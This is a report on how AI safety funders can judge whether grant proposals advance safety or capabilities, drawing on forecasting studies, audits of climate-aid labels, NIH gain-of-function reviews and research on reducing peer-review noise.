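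Wen and colleagues report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, and compare this with agreement between committees at NeurIPS. The comparison overstates the experts' agreement, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. If five people each tossed a coin, they would match the majority 69% of the time on average. The experts agreed slightly more often than that, and their predictions were right about as often as coin tosses would be.

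A language model did better. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search older papers. The model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. Before fine-tuning, it did little better than chance. Adding the names of famous AI labs to the losing ideas barely changed its choices, though those names might influence human reviewers more.

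The model's result on new work is less certain. It got 21 of 33 pairs right when the pairs involved unpublished ideas, so it couldn't have seen the answers. Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 is also far behind today's best models, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what a funder could get from one of them.

Other researchers have since tried smaller models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training models with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public benchmark leaderboards, again to predict which idea will score higher before anyone runs the experiment. A funder could afford to run a model that small on every application it receives. But the model would predict only benchmark scores, and leaderboards don't record whether a better score was good for the world.

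### From research results to safety value

The coin-toss result seems to cast doubt on whether panels can judge differential safety value. If experts can't tell which of two methods will work better, they seem unlikely to predict correctly how the methods will affect AI safety and capabilities.

Technical success may matter less than it seems, though, for sorting projects into good and bad. Suppose that a fully successful project would add 4 units of safety progress and 10 of capability progress, and that λ, the harm per unit of capability, is 0.3. Then the project's net value is V = 4 − 0.3 × 10 = +1. If the project only half succeeds, it adds 2 units of safety and 5 of capability, and V = +0.5. A reviewer who expected full success would still have been right that the project was worth doing. With λ at 0.5, V would be −1 for full success and −0.5 for half, so the project would be bad either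 way. When safety and capability progress rise and fall in proportion, the sign of V depends on their ratio, and a reviewer who understands what the method is for may judge that ratio fairly well without knowing whether the method will work.

This helps less when a project can succeed in different ways. A project to read a model's internal signals might fail to catch deception but still discover a cheaper way to train models. Reviewers then need separate forecasts of B and C, and the unexpected combinations of the two cause the harm.

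Both forecasts also require an estimate of what would happen without the grant. Suppose a reviewer thinks AI companies have a 70% chance of using a method within three years if the funder pays for it, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. By this estimate, the grant raises the chance by 10 percentage points. If the second figure should have been 40%, the grant raises the chance by 30 points, and the reviewer has understated the side effect by a factor of three. Over many similar grants, reviewers can check the 70% forecast against how often companies used the methods, but they can't check the 60% forecast because they can't observe what would have happened to those projects without funding.

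Reviewers can therefore be well calibrated on every prediction they can check and still be badly wrong about the value of their grants. People arguing about RLHF faced the same difficulty.

The other obstacle is a lack of feedback. People who forecast replications eventually find out whether they were right, but AI safety grantmakers mostly don't. The Long-Term Future Fund's scores are a sort of forecast, but they aren't tied to a specific event or date, so nobody can mark them right or wrong. Ten years of reviewing could therefore make someone more confident without making them more accurate.

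### Forecasts a funder could check

Some funders have paid for forecasts and had them scored, as DARPA did in SCORE. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes prediction markets that researchers ran on the results of DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme. These markets are closer to what a safety funder needs, because the forecasts were about studies from the funder's own programme. But the forecasts covered only what the studies would find, and a safety funder also wants to know what other people will do with the findings.

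It could ask reviewers to forecast nearer-term events that bear on safety value. None of these would measure V, and each has an obvious weakness.

| Event to forecast | What it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A capabilities paper builds on the result within two years | C | AI companies don't publish everything they use |
| The finished method raises a model's scores on general benchmarks chosen in advance | C | A company might get much more out of the method than the grantee did |
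| An AI company reports using the method in a released model | B and C | The company may be using it for safety, for performance or for both |
| A safety team with no ties to the applicant uses the result within two years | B | Popular tools aren't always useful ones |
| Another group independently gets the same result within a year | The counterfactual | Once the first result is public, the others may drop the project or copy it |

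The first of these is probably the most practical. "Builds on" should mean that the later paper uses the method, data or code in its own experiments, since researchers often cite work out of politeness. The funder would also have to define a capabilities paper, but only by topic, which is the easier kind of label to apply. Judges who hadn't seen the forecasts could then read the papers that cite each project and decide which ones qualify.

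The two-year limit gives reviewers answers while they are still reviewing, but important side effects can take longer to appear. OpenAI released ChatGPT about five years after Christiano began working on RLHF there. A forecast that no AI company would sell a product trained with the method within two years would have scored very well. The funder could also ask for five-year forecasts, though it would have to wait longer to learn from them.

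Brier scores can also mislead when the event being predicted is rare. If capabilities papers build on only 10% of safety projects, a reviewer who always says 10% will have a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. Reviewers should therefore be compared with 0.09. A portfolio of 40 grants would include about four such events, too few to tell which reviewers predict well, so small funders would have to pool their records or wait several years.

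Outcomes would be missing for rejected proposals here too. If a panel forecasts a 70% chance of a large side effect, the funder will probably say no, and the panel will never learn whether it was right. The funder would end up with many scored forecasts of 5% and hardly any of 70%. It could recover some of the missing outcomes by following rejected applicants who find money elsewhere. It would also learn how many rejected projects went ahead anyway, which is the best available evidence on what happens without a grant. But applicants who find other money aren't typical of those rejected, and their projects may have changed since the panel saw them.

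A funder that doesn't want to wait for results could take 100 applications from five years ago, hide the names and dates, and ask current reviewers to forecast outcomes that are already known. Reviewers would recognise some of the projects, and the funder would have to discard those answers, just as Wen and colleagues discarded answers from experts who had already read both ideas. Hindsight would be harder to remove, because a reviewer in 2026 knows which methods the field took up and can't easily forget it. Newcomers might therefore make better test subjects than veterans, even if the funder most wants to test veterans.

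## How often labels of purpose are wrong, and what follows for a funder

Governments label development aid projects by purpose too, and researchers have rechecked thousands of these labels. Rich countries promised in 1992 to help poorer ones deal with climate change, and in 2009 they set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for this by 2020. Most of them measure their progress partly by the labels on their own aid projects, so they have a reason to apply the climate label to as many projects as they can.

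### Aid projects marked as climate projects

Donors report their projects to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and give each one a score called a Rio marker. A project scores 2 if climate change is a "principal" objective, without which the donor would not have funded it. It scores 1 if climate change is a "significant" objective, meaning that the project has other main aims but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with climate change, and 0 if it has no climate objective. One marker covers mitigation (reducing greenhouse gas emissions), and a newer one covers adaptation (coping with a changing climate). Donors score their own projects, and according to Devpolicy's *Assessing Australia's climate adaptation aid* nobody audits the results.

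Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, rechecked all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation in 2012 (the United States marked none that year). They looked for a clear link to adaptation in each project's title and description, because the OECD's rules require the project's documents to state the objective explicitly. They counted an allusion to building resilience as a clear link.

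| Label | Donors' count | Count after the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation is the principal objective | 1,393 | 874 |
| Adaptation is a significant objective | 3,807 | 443 |
| Not adaptation | 0 | 3,444 |
| Too little information | 0 | 439 |

Donors claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation aid, but only $2.35 billion of it qualified. Two-thirds of the projects had no explicit link to adaptation. One of the rejected projects was the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue.

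The stricter label was much more accurate. Weikmans and colleagues questioned more than a third of the projects that donors had marked as principal, but nearly nine in ten of those marked as significant. An official who marks an objective as principal has to claim that the project would not exist without it. Marking it as significant only requires thinking of some way the project helps, and almost any project on farming or water helps people cope with bad weather. AI safety research is similarly hard to label, because much ordinary machine learning research could help with safety somehow.

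The 66% is the share of projects whose public descriptions showed no adaptation objective, and some of those projects may have had one. Many descriptions were very short, and the officials may have known more, an objection the OECD had raised to an earlier recheck. Weikmans and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that in some countries the staff who chose the scores had no more information than the public record. They also coded each project only once, so it is unknown how often two of them would have agreed. A project that states an adaptation objective and then achieves nothing still counts as correctly labelled, because the marker records purpose rather than effect.

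Most of the mistakes involved projects in related areas. Among the projects with no adaptation component, 56% concerned some other part of the environment and 14% emissions, while 28% had nothing to do with either. A panel judging AI research might likewise make most of its mistakes on projects in neighbouring areas such as reliability.

Other rechecks also found many wrong labels. Weikmans and colleagues cite two earlier ones that rejected 65% and 70% of the projects donors had claimed. Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022) reports that classifying 2.7 million project descriptions with a language model gave a climate finance total for 2016–2019 about 64% below the official figure. All of these rechecks relied largely on the same short descriptions, so they could all be wrong in the same way. But a Swedish review of Sweden's own aid found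 only half of the adaptation labels correct, and donors have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own mistakes.

### The projects that donors missed

Rechecking marked projects can't reveal how many climate projects the donors failed to mark. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, looked for both wrongly marked and wrongly unmarked projects among 636,962 projects from 21 donors between 1995 and 2008. They searched the project descriptions for keywords, read the matches, and discarded most of them because the words appeared in unrelated contexts. Then they reread all 8,854 marked projects that weren't on the resulting list.

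| | Not climate-related | Unclear | Climate-related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor used the marker | 3,226 | 2,867 | 4,321 | 10,414 |
| Donor didn't use it | 614,310 | 0 | 12,238 | 626,548 |

About 31% of the marks were clearly wrong, including those given to a tobacco control project, a film festival about love, and a Belgian project on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Another 28% of the marked projects had descriptions with too little detail to judge.

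Donors had also missed almost three times as many climate projects as they had correctly marked. This overstates their error, because Michaelowa and Michaelowa counted both mitigation and adaptation projects, while the marker then covered only mitigation. Donors marked 2,798 of the 6,052 mitigation projects, or 46%. Some donors had also started using the marker late or applied it to only part of their aid.

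However, the count of 12,238 missed projects is probably too low. The list had only 1,560 marked projects before the rereading and 4,321 at the end, so rereading added at least 2,761 that the keyword search had overlooked. Nobody reread the unmarked projects that the search overlooked.

A safety funder that rechecked only the projects it funded would likewise learn nothing about the safety projects it had turned away.

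### Rewards for a label

Mistakes caused only by carelessness would not depend on a country's politics. Michaelowa and Michaelowa compared donors' marks with political conditions in each country, controlling for what the projects were about. For every extra percentage point of green members in a country's parliament, the share of projects that its officials marked rose by about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers used green seats to measure how much voters cared about the environment. Such voters reward a government for climate projects but can seldom check what the projects do. Over-marking was less common under left-wing governments, which the researchers took to be more committed to real climate policy.

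Michaelowa and Michaelowa describe these effects as relatively small, but donors marked only 1.6% of all projects, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points increases that share by about 6%. The link with green seats was statistically significant in most of their models but not all. The models explained at most about 15% of the variation in marking, so haste and confusion could explain much of the rest.

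Australia is a clearer case, because labels changed on projects that were already running. *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* (Wood and Leng, 2025) found that the share of Australian aid projects marked as adaptation began to rise rapidly in 2019, although total aid did not. A substantial part of that year's increase came from existing projects that Australia had not claimed as adaptation before. Most of the overall growth was in the looser "significant" label.

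Before 2019, projects in countries more vulnerable to climate change were more likely to get the "significant" label, but after 2019 they were less likely to. If officials were only catching up on projects they should have marked all along, that link could have weakened, but it is hard to see why it would have reversed.

Funding under the looser label also grew faster among donors as a group. Devex's *Study highlights rise in 'climate finance' for non-climate projects* reports that funding for projects in which climate change was not the main motive has risen tenfold since the 2009 goal, while funding for projects in which it was the principal objective has tripled.

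Applicants for AI safety grants have a similar incentive, which is one suspected cause of safetywashing. That incentive would lead them to mislabel capabilities projects as safety more often than the reverse. Reviewers don't share it, so the climate figures are a better guide to how far a panel should trust applicants' labels than to how often the panel itself will be wrong.

Rereading AI proposals would probably expose fewer errors than rereading aid descriptions did. Weikmans and colleagues could reject many projects because the donor had written nothing about adaptation. An applicant for a safety grant will mention safety, so a reviewer has to work out whether the experiments match the stated safety purpose.

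Even a complete and honest description may not show what a project added. Rich countries promised "additional" climate money, meaning money they would not otherwise have given. According to *How do we determine what counts as "climate" aid?*, the United Nations climate convention concluded that anywhere from virtually none to almost all of the finance provided after a 2009 summit could count as additional, depending on the method of analysis. A research project's differential safety value likewise depends on what would have happened without it.

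### Reviewing biology for misuse

Some research on dangerous pathogens could help people either prevent or cause an outbreak. US officials have repeatedly tried to separate acceptable projects from unacceptable ones. In this field, the label brings a penalty instead of a reward.

In late 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that two papers on bird flu be published only with key details removed. In March 2012, it recommended publishing revised versions of both. Its members had new information as well as new drafts, so the reversal suggests that a judgment about misuse can depend on facts missing from the document reviewers first receive. For the same reason, the reversal isn't a clean measure of inconsistency. The research also led to a year-long moratorium on work of this kind, as Akst reported in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In October 2014, the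 government paused funding for a wider set of "gain-of-function" experiments, which alter what a pathogen can do, while it reviewed the whole category.

In 2025, NIH leaders and staff at its infectious-disease institute disagreed about how certain reviewers had to be before flagging a project. A White House order had told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that its leaders had asked the institute to identify projects that could *potentially* meet the definition. The institute's staff drew up a list, then cut it to the projects they themselves judged to meet the definition. NIH's principal deputy director called for the full list and ordered a temporary pause for every project on it.

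Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among the 40 or more that NIH suspended. It cited a Washington Post report that the deputy director had added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included projects that posed minimal risk to the public.

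On NIH's account, staff and leadership could have agreed about every project and still produced different lists. If both thought a study had a 10% chance of meeting the definition, it would belong on a list of projects that might be dangerous but not on a list of projects that probably are. An AI safety funder that asks reviewers to flag "possible capabilities research" without defining "possible" should expect the same confusion.

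The policy that followed defines dangerous research as work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of several listed outcomes and could seriously harm society, according to NIH's summary, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The quoted phrase covers a project's intent, its effect and its predicted effect, so it is harder to evade than the AI funders' exclusions. But reviewers may disagree about whether a "substantial" risk means 5% or 50%. Some scientists who wanted tighter rules still feared that the vague wording would complicate decisions, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

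Broad wording can also fail to distinguish studying a danger from increasing it. Treatment Action Group argued that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies examined drug resistance that already exists, yet 12 of them fell under a clause about making a pathogen resistant. Similarly, an AI safety funder with a rule against making models deceptive would exclude a project that trains a small model to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception.

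The new policy calls for a single review body, which CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes as a government board that will advise funding agencies on individual proposals. One board should be more consistent than many separate offices, but it could repeat a mistake across every agency.

NIH had also asked grantees to classify their own work. A notice of 18 June 2025 gave them until 30 June to report any ongoing project that met the definition. Grantees could lose funding for any project they reported, so they had an incentive to report too little, whereas in climate aid the incentive was to report too much.

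### Why the same panel can be right more or less often

The share of a panel's flags that are correct depends on how many of the proposals are capabilities research, as well as on how good the reviewers are. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 150 are really capabilities research. Its panel flags 70% of those 150 (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the rest (its specificity). These figures are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI proposals.

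The panel flags 105 of the 150 capabilities proposals and misses 45. It also flags 85 of the 850 safety proposals by mistake, so 55% of its 190 flags are correct. The next table adds two other pools of proposals for the same panel.

| Capabilities proposals in 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Passed | Share of passes that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 130 | 27% | 870 | 1.7% |
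| 150 | 190 | 55% | 810 | 5.6% |
| 400 | 340 | 82% | 660 | 18% |

A small fund whose applicants mostly come from safety fellowships might resemble the top row, where nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. Rejecting every flagged proposal would then turn away 95 safety projects to stop 35 others. A large open call that attracts ordinary machine learning groups might be closer to the bottom row, where a flag is much more likely to be correct but a pass is less so.

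Climate aid shows how strong this effect can be. If Michaelowa and Michaelowa's recoding is correct, and leaving aside the unclear cases, donors wrongly marked only 0.5% of the projects unrelated to climate change, a specificity of 99.5%. Even so, 43% of their marks were wrong, because only 2.6% of the projects were climate-related and even a low error rate on the rest produced many wrong marks.

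Studies of how often reviewers agree offer a rough check on whether 70% and 90% are plausible. If two panels with those rates judged the pool with 150 capabilities proposals and made their errors independently, each would flag about 43% of the proposals the other flagged, and kappa would be 0.30. That is close to the 0.34 for accepting or rejecting papers at NeurIPS, but well above the 0.11 for flagging papers for ethics review. The comparison is loose because kappa depends on how rare flags are, but a real panel judging capability side effects might well do worse than the hypothetical panels.

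The error rate among grants can also differ from the error rate among proposals that pass. The funder in the example may have money for only 70 of the 810 proposals that pass. If capabilities projects tend to have more impressive pilot results than safety projects, they could be twice as likely to win a grant. They would then make up 10.5% of the grants, compared with 5.6% of the proposals that pass.

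### Estimating the true share from the flags

A funder might want to know how much capabilities research it receives, for example to compare two calls. The share of proposals that the panel flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If *p* is the true share of capabilities proposals, then

flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

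*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the main example, the panel flagged 190 of 1,000, so *p* = (0.19 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.60 = 0.15, which is correct.

The formula works only if the funder knows the panel's error rates. With the same 190 flags, different assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated share of capabilities proposals |
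|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 15.0% |
| 50% | 90% | 22.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 21.5% |
| 70% | 85% | 7.3% |
| 70% | 80% | −2.0% |

A change of five percentage points in the assumed specificity can halve the estimate. The last result is impossible, which rules out the assumption that the panel flagged a fifth of all safety proposals by mistake. The panel would then have made at least 200 flags.

A funder could estimate the error rates of labels based on topic by asking a careful second group to relabel a sample. The sample would have to be fairly large and include proposals the panel passed as well as those it flagged. A random 100 of the 810 passes would contain between five and six errors on average, but could easily contain two or ten. Relabeling wouldn't work for labels based on effect, because the second group would be guessing too.

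The error rates may also change over time. Once applicants learn which phrases lead to a flag, they will avoid them, and the panel's sensitivity will fall even if the reviewers are as careful as before. Australia's relabelling in 2019 shows how quickly reported purposes can change while the projects stay the same. A rate measured on last year's proposals may therefore give the wrong correction this year.

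### Setting the threshold by the costs of the two errors

Reviewers can decide how suspicious a proposal must look before they flag it, even though they can't become more perceptive on demand. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Suppose that a reviewer thinks a proposal has a probability *p* of being capabilities research. Funding a capabilities project by mistake costs *m*, and turning away a safety project by mistake costs *a*. The expected cost of passing the proposal is *p* × *m*, and the expected cost of rejecting it is (1 − *p*) × *a*. Rejecting it is better when

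*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

If funding a capabilities project is as bad as rejecting a safety project, the threshold for rejecting a proposal is a 50% chance that it is capabilities research. If funding a capabilities project is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and most of the proposals rejected just above that level will be safety research. The funder has to accept this in advance, or it will mistake correct use of the rule for a failure by the panel.

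The losses from wrongly rejecting a project and from wrongly funding it both depend on what else the funder could do with the money. Suppose a project has a differential safety value of +2 if it is safety research and −3 if it is capabilities research, and the next proposal in line is worth +1.5. Wrongly rejecting the project loses only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, because the money goes to something nearly as good. Wrongly funding it loses 1.5 − (−3) = 4.5. The threshold is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5) = 10%. If the money would otherwise do nothing, the losses are 2 and 3, and the threshold rises to 40%.

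A funder with many good applicants can therefore be much more suspicious than one that struggles to spend its budget. The AI Security Institute's highly selective resilience programme, for example, probably had several good projects just below the cutoff. But if reviewers are most suspicious of unfamiliar ideas, they will reject more of them, and the proposals funded instead may repeat work the funder already supports.

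The same reasoning applies to a panel's overall strictness. In this invented comparison, each panel judges 1,000 proposals, 150 of them for capabilities projects. The last three columns give the weighted total of each panel's errors, with each wrongly flagged safety proposal counting as 1.

| Panel | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Cost if a miss counts 1 | Cost if it counts 5 | Cost if it counts 10 |
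|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 96% | 75 | 34 | 109 | 409 | 784 |
| Moderate | 70% | 90% | 45 | 85 | 130 | 310 | 535 |
| Strict | 90% | 70% | 15 | 255 | 270 | 330 | 405 |

The lenient panel is best if the two errors are equally bad, the moderate one if a miss is five times as bad, and the strict one if it is ten times as bad. The best choice also depends on the base rate. If the pool had 400 capabilities proposals and the two errors were equally bad, the moderate panel would be best, because its errors would total 180, compared with 224 for the lenient panel and 220 for the strict one.

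Reviewers who disagree about λ, the harm from each unit of capability progress, will use different values of *m*, so one may flag a proposal at a 10% chance and another only at 60%. The funder could set *m* itself and ask reviewers only for the probability. It would still have to choose a value for λ, but it would apply the same value to every proposal.

The harm done by wrongly flagging a project also depends on what happens next. NIH's leaders could reasonably want a long list if each project on it were quickly reviewed again. But when NIH announced the new policy in July 2026, about a year after the suspensions, it said that flagged research would stay paused until new procedures were in place. A year without money can end a project or send its staff elsewhere, so a temporary pause may do almost as much harm as a rejection.

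A simple count of errors gives every project equal weight. In the recheck of adaptation aid, the ten largest projects accounted for $1.8 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors claimed, and eight of the ten had an inflated label. Projects also differ in how much harm they could do, so a safety funder should use a lower threshold for those that could do more. If wrongly funding a project would do 49.5 units of harm and wrongly rejecting it would do 0.5, the threshold is 1%. Few reviewers can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so for such a project the funder may do better to negotiate changes that limit the harm, such as an agreement not to publish the training method.

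## Methods for reducing noise in panel judgments

A funder can choose a sensible threshold for rejecting proposals and still apply it inconsistently, because one reviewer may estimate a 10% chance that a project is capabilities research where another estimates 40%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) divides this variation into three parts, and Hesselberg and colleagues used the same division in their study of Norwegian funders. Level noise comes from differences in how harsh or generous reviewers are overall. Pattern noise comes from reviewers' individual reactions to particular proposals, such as a theorist's dislike of experiments. Occasion noise is variation in the scores one person would give the same proposal on different days. Most remedies reduce only one or two of these.

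### More reviewers

Averaging independent reviews reduces all three. Suppose the scores from single reviews have a total variance of 1, of which a share *r* comes from differences between proposals and the rest, 1 − *r*, is noise. Averaging *k* reviews leaves the first part alone and divides the second by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

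reliability of *k* reviews = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite a reliability of 0.19 for a single review of a science proposal. The model estimate for ICLR's 2027 papers is the same. The last column below shows how closely the average would correlate with the verdict of an unlimited number of reviewers.

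| Reviews per proposal | Reliability | Correlation with an unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 17 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Going from three reviews to six adds 0.17 to reliability, while going from 12 to 17 adds only 0.06. Few funders can afford even 12. The four Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

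A study by Sorrell and colleagues (2018), which Wang describes, seems to suggest that funders can stop adding reviewers much sooner. Across 280 applications, the average review score predicted the funding board's decision better than a single reviewer's score did (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.62), and using more than four reviewers barely improved the prediction. But the board's decisions were noisy too, so predicting them well doesn't show that the reviewers judged the proposals well.

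Adding reviewers doesn't remove a bias they all share, and averaging their scores can hide a problem that only a few of them notice. Suppose one expert in five would recognise that a proposed monitoring tool also makes training cheaper. Three randomly chosen reviewers have a 51% chance of including nobody who notices, and twelve have only a 7% chance. But if just one of the twelve notices and marks the project down by six points, the average falls by half a point, which looks like ordinary variation. A funder that pays for more reviewers should therefore collect their warnings separately from their scores.

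### Discussion

Many panels meet after scoring so that members can correct one another. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect with four mock NIH panels that drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. All 42 reviewers had held NIH cancer grants. Each panel discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, spending about 15 minutes on each one.

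The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All panel members, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion brought scores within each panel closer together but widened the differences between panels. Before meeting, two panels gave one application the same average score of 3.0 (lower is better). In one panel, the application's three reviewers each announced a 4 after the discussion. The chair remarked that the panel had heard serious concerns and that 4 was "a very high score", and all three changed to 5. The other panel's average stayed at 3.0.

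The chair may well have been right about that application. But when one remark sways a whole panel, adding more members doesn't average out its influence.

The loss of agreement between panels is less certain than the gain within them. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, and the average gap between panels' scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points, a change that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In an earlier Finnish experiment, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which judged the same 65 health research applications. According to Wang, the panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

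Discussion also changes few decisions relative to its cost. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

There is still a good case for letting reviewers exchange facts. If one reviewer knows that two AI companies already use a method, the others should hear about it before they estimate what the grant would add. To reduce social pressure, the funder can collect scores first, circulate the factual points without names or scores, and then let everyone revise in private. It should keep both sets of scores, because a revision that follows a new fact is more credible than one that only moves towards the group.

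### Scoring the parts separately

A reviewer who gives a proposal a single score has to forecast its safety progress (B) and capability side effects (C), guess what would happen without the grant, and decide how much capability progress matters (λ). *Noise* recommends breaking complex judgments like this into parts, judging each part independently, and leaving the overall verdict until the end. For a safety funder, that would mean getting separate estimates of B, C and what would happen without the grant, and setting λ itself.

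The benefit can be large when reviewers differ over λ. Suppose that reviewers' estimates of B for a project average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, their estimates of C average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and their values of λ average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If these vary independently, the variance of V = B − λC is

1² + (0.4² × 2²) + (5² × 0.2²) + (0.2² × 2²) = 1 + 0.64 + 1 + 0.16 = 2.80

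If the funder fixes λ at 0.4, the last two terms disappear and the variance falls to 1.64. Three reviewers then give as steady an average as five would have given before. This requires no extra reading, but if the funder's λ is wrong, it will be wrong for every proposal.

Evidence from the Norwegian funders modestly supports adding more structure. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 6% less disagreement in in-depth reviews, which gave reviewers more responsibility for the assessment, than in ordinary panel reviews. The funders didn't assign these roles at random, so the difference could have other causes. The researchers think clearer criteria, structured forms and example proposals are more promising than trying to correct individual reviewers, but they expect only small improvements.

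Even when a form asks for B and C separately, a reviewer who likes a proposal may give it a high B and then a low C to match. Guthrie and colleagues note that NIH reviewers' scores for innovation closely follow their overall scores, which could mean that innovative proposals are better or that a general impression affects every score. A funder could guard against the influence of general impressions by asking some reviewers only about B and others only about C. Those estimating C would need the technical plan but not the explanation of why the project would be good for safety.

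### Training and feedback

The most encouraging trial of reviewer training is by Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*. They randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video on how to use NIH's 9-point scale. Professors who saw the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. The intraclass correlation was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it.

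These figures are far above anything in ordinary grant review because the professors scored four one-sentence descriptions, taken word for word from NIH's scoring guide, rather than actual proposals. One described a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, for which the correct score was 5. The trial shows that many experienced reviewers don't know what the numbers mean and that a short video can teach them. But reviewers who have learned that a moderate weakness means a 5 can still disagree about whether a particular weakness is moderate.

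A trial with real proposals was less successful. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomised 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder. Some received reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's, and the rest received only general information. On a 10-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. The gap shrank by about the same amount in both groups, so the individual reports had no clear effect.

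Evidence that training improves reviewing is weak. A Cochrane review cited by Hesselberg and colleagues (2026) found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method works. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the British Medical Journal in which reviewers who used a self-taught package found more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement didn't seem to last.

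Training for a safety panel could use finished projects to show what values of C mean. Reviewers could learn, for instance, that C = 1 means about as much capability progress as a typical conference paper on training methods. This would remove one source of scatter with little effort. But if the trainer teaches that a whole research area has no side effects, reviewers will agree more closely while making the same mistakes, and the training will look successful if judged by agreement.

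### Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers

A funder can estimate how harsh each reviewer is by comparing their scores on shared proposals, then adjust the scores. Suppose that Ana gives proposal P a 4 and proposal Q a 6, while Ben gives Q an 8 and proposal R a 7. Before correction, Q and R both average 7. But Ben scored Q two points higher than Ana did. If he is generally two points more generous, his 7 for R is equivalent to a 5 on Ana's scale, and R ranks below Q.

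The correction works only if reviewers have enough proposals in common. If Ben shares only Q with the other reviewers, nobody can tell whether he is generous or just likes Q. If two groups of reviewers have no proposals in common, directly or through other reviewers, the funder can't tell whether one group is harsher or received worse proposals.

Correcting for reviewers' general leniency or strictness may make little difference in practice. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing it entirely would reduce disagreement at the Norwegian funders by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement concerned particular applications. However, the correction could matter more to an applicant whose three reviewers all happen to be harsh, and it takes almost no work once the scores are in a spreadsheet.

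This correction also can't account for differences in λ, which affect scores only for projects with side effects. If a reviewer has a high λ, correcting for their average harshness would unfairly raise their scores for harmless projects and still leave their scores for harmful ones lower than other reviewers' scores. Setting the same λ for all reviewers in advance works better.

### Lotteries near the funding line

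Near the cutoff, a ranking can look much more precise than it is. Suppose two proposals have average scores of 5.2 and 4.9 from three reviewers each, and reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference of 0.3 has a standard error of about 1.2, so the chance that the higher-scoring proposal is actually better is at most about 60%.

Heyard and colleagues (2022) reanalysed Swiss proposal scores and reached the same conclusion about rankings near the funding line. Wang reports that they proposed funding the clear winners, rejecting the clear losers and drawing lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a ballot in one scheme, after reviewers screen the applications. Its applicants favour random selection by about two to one.

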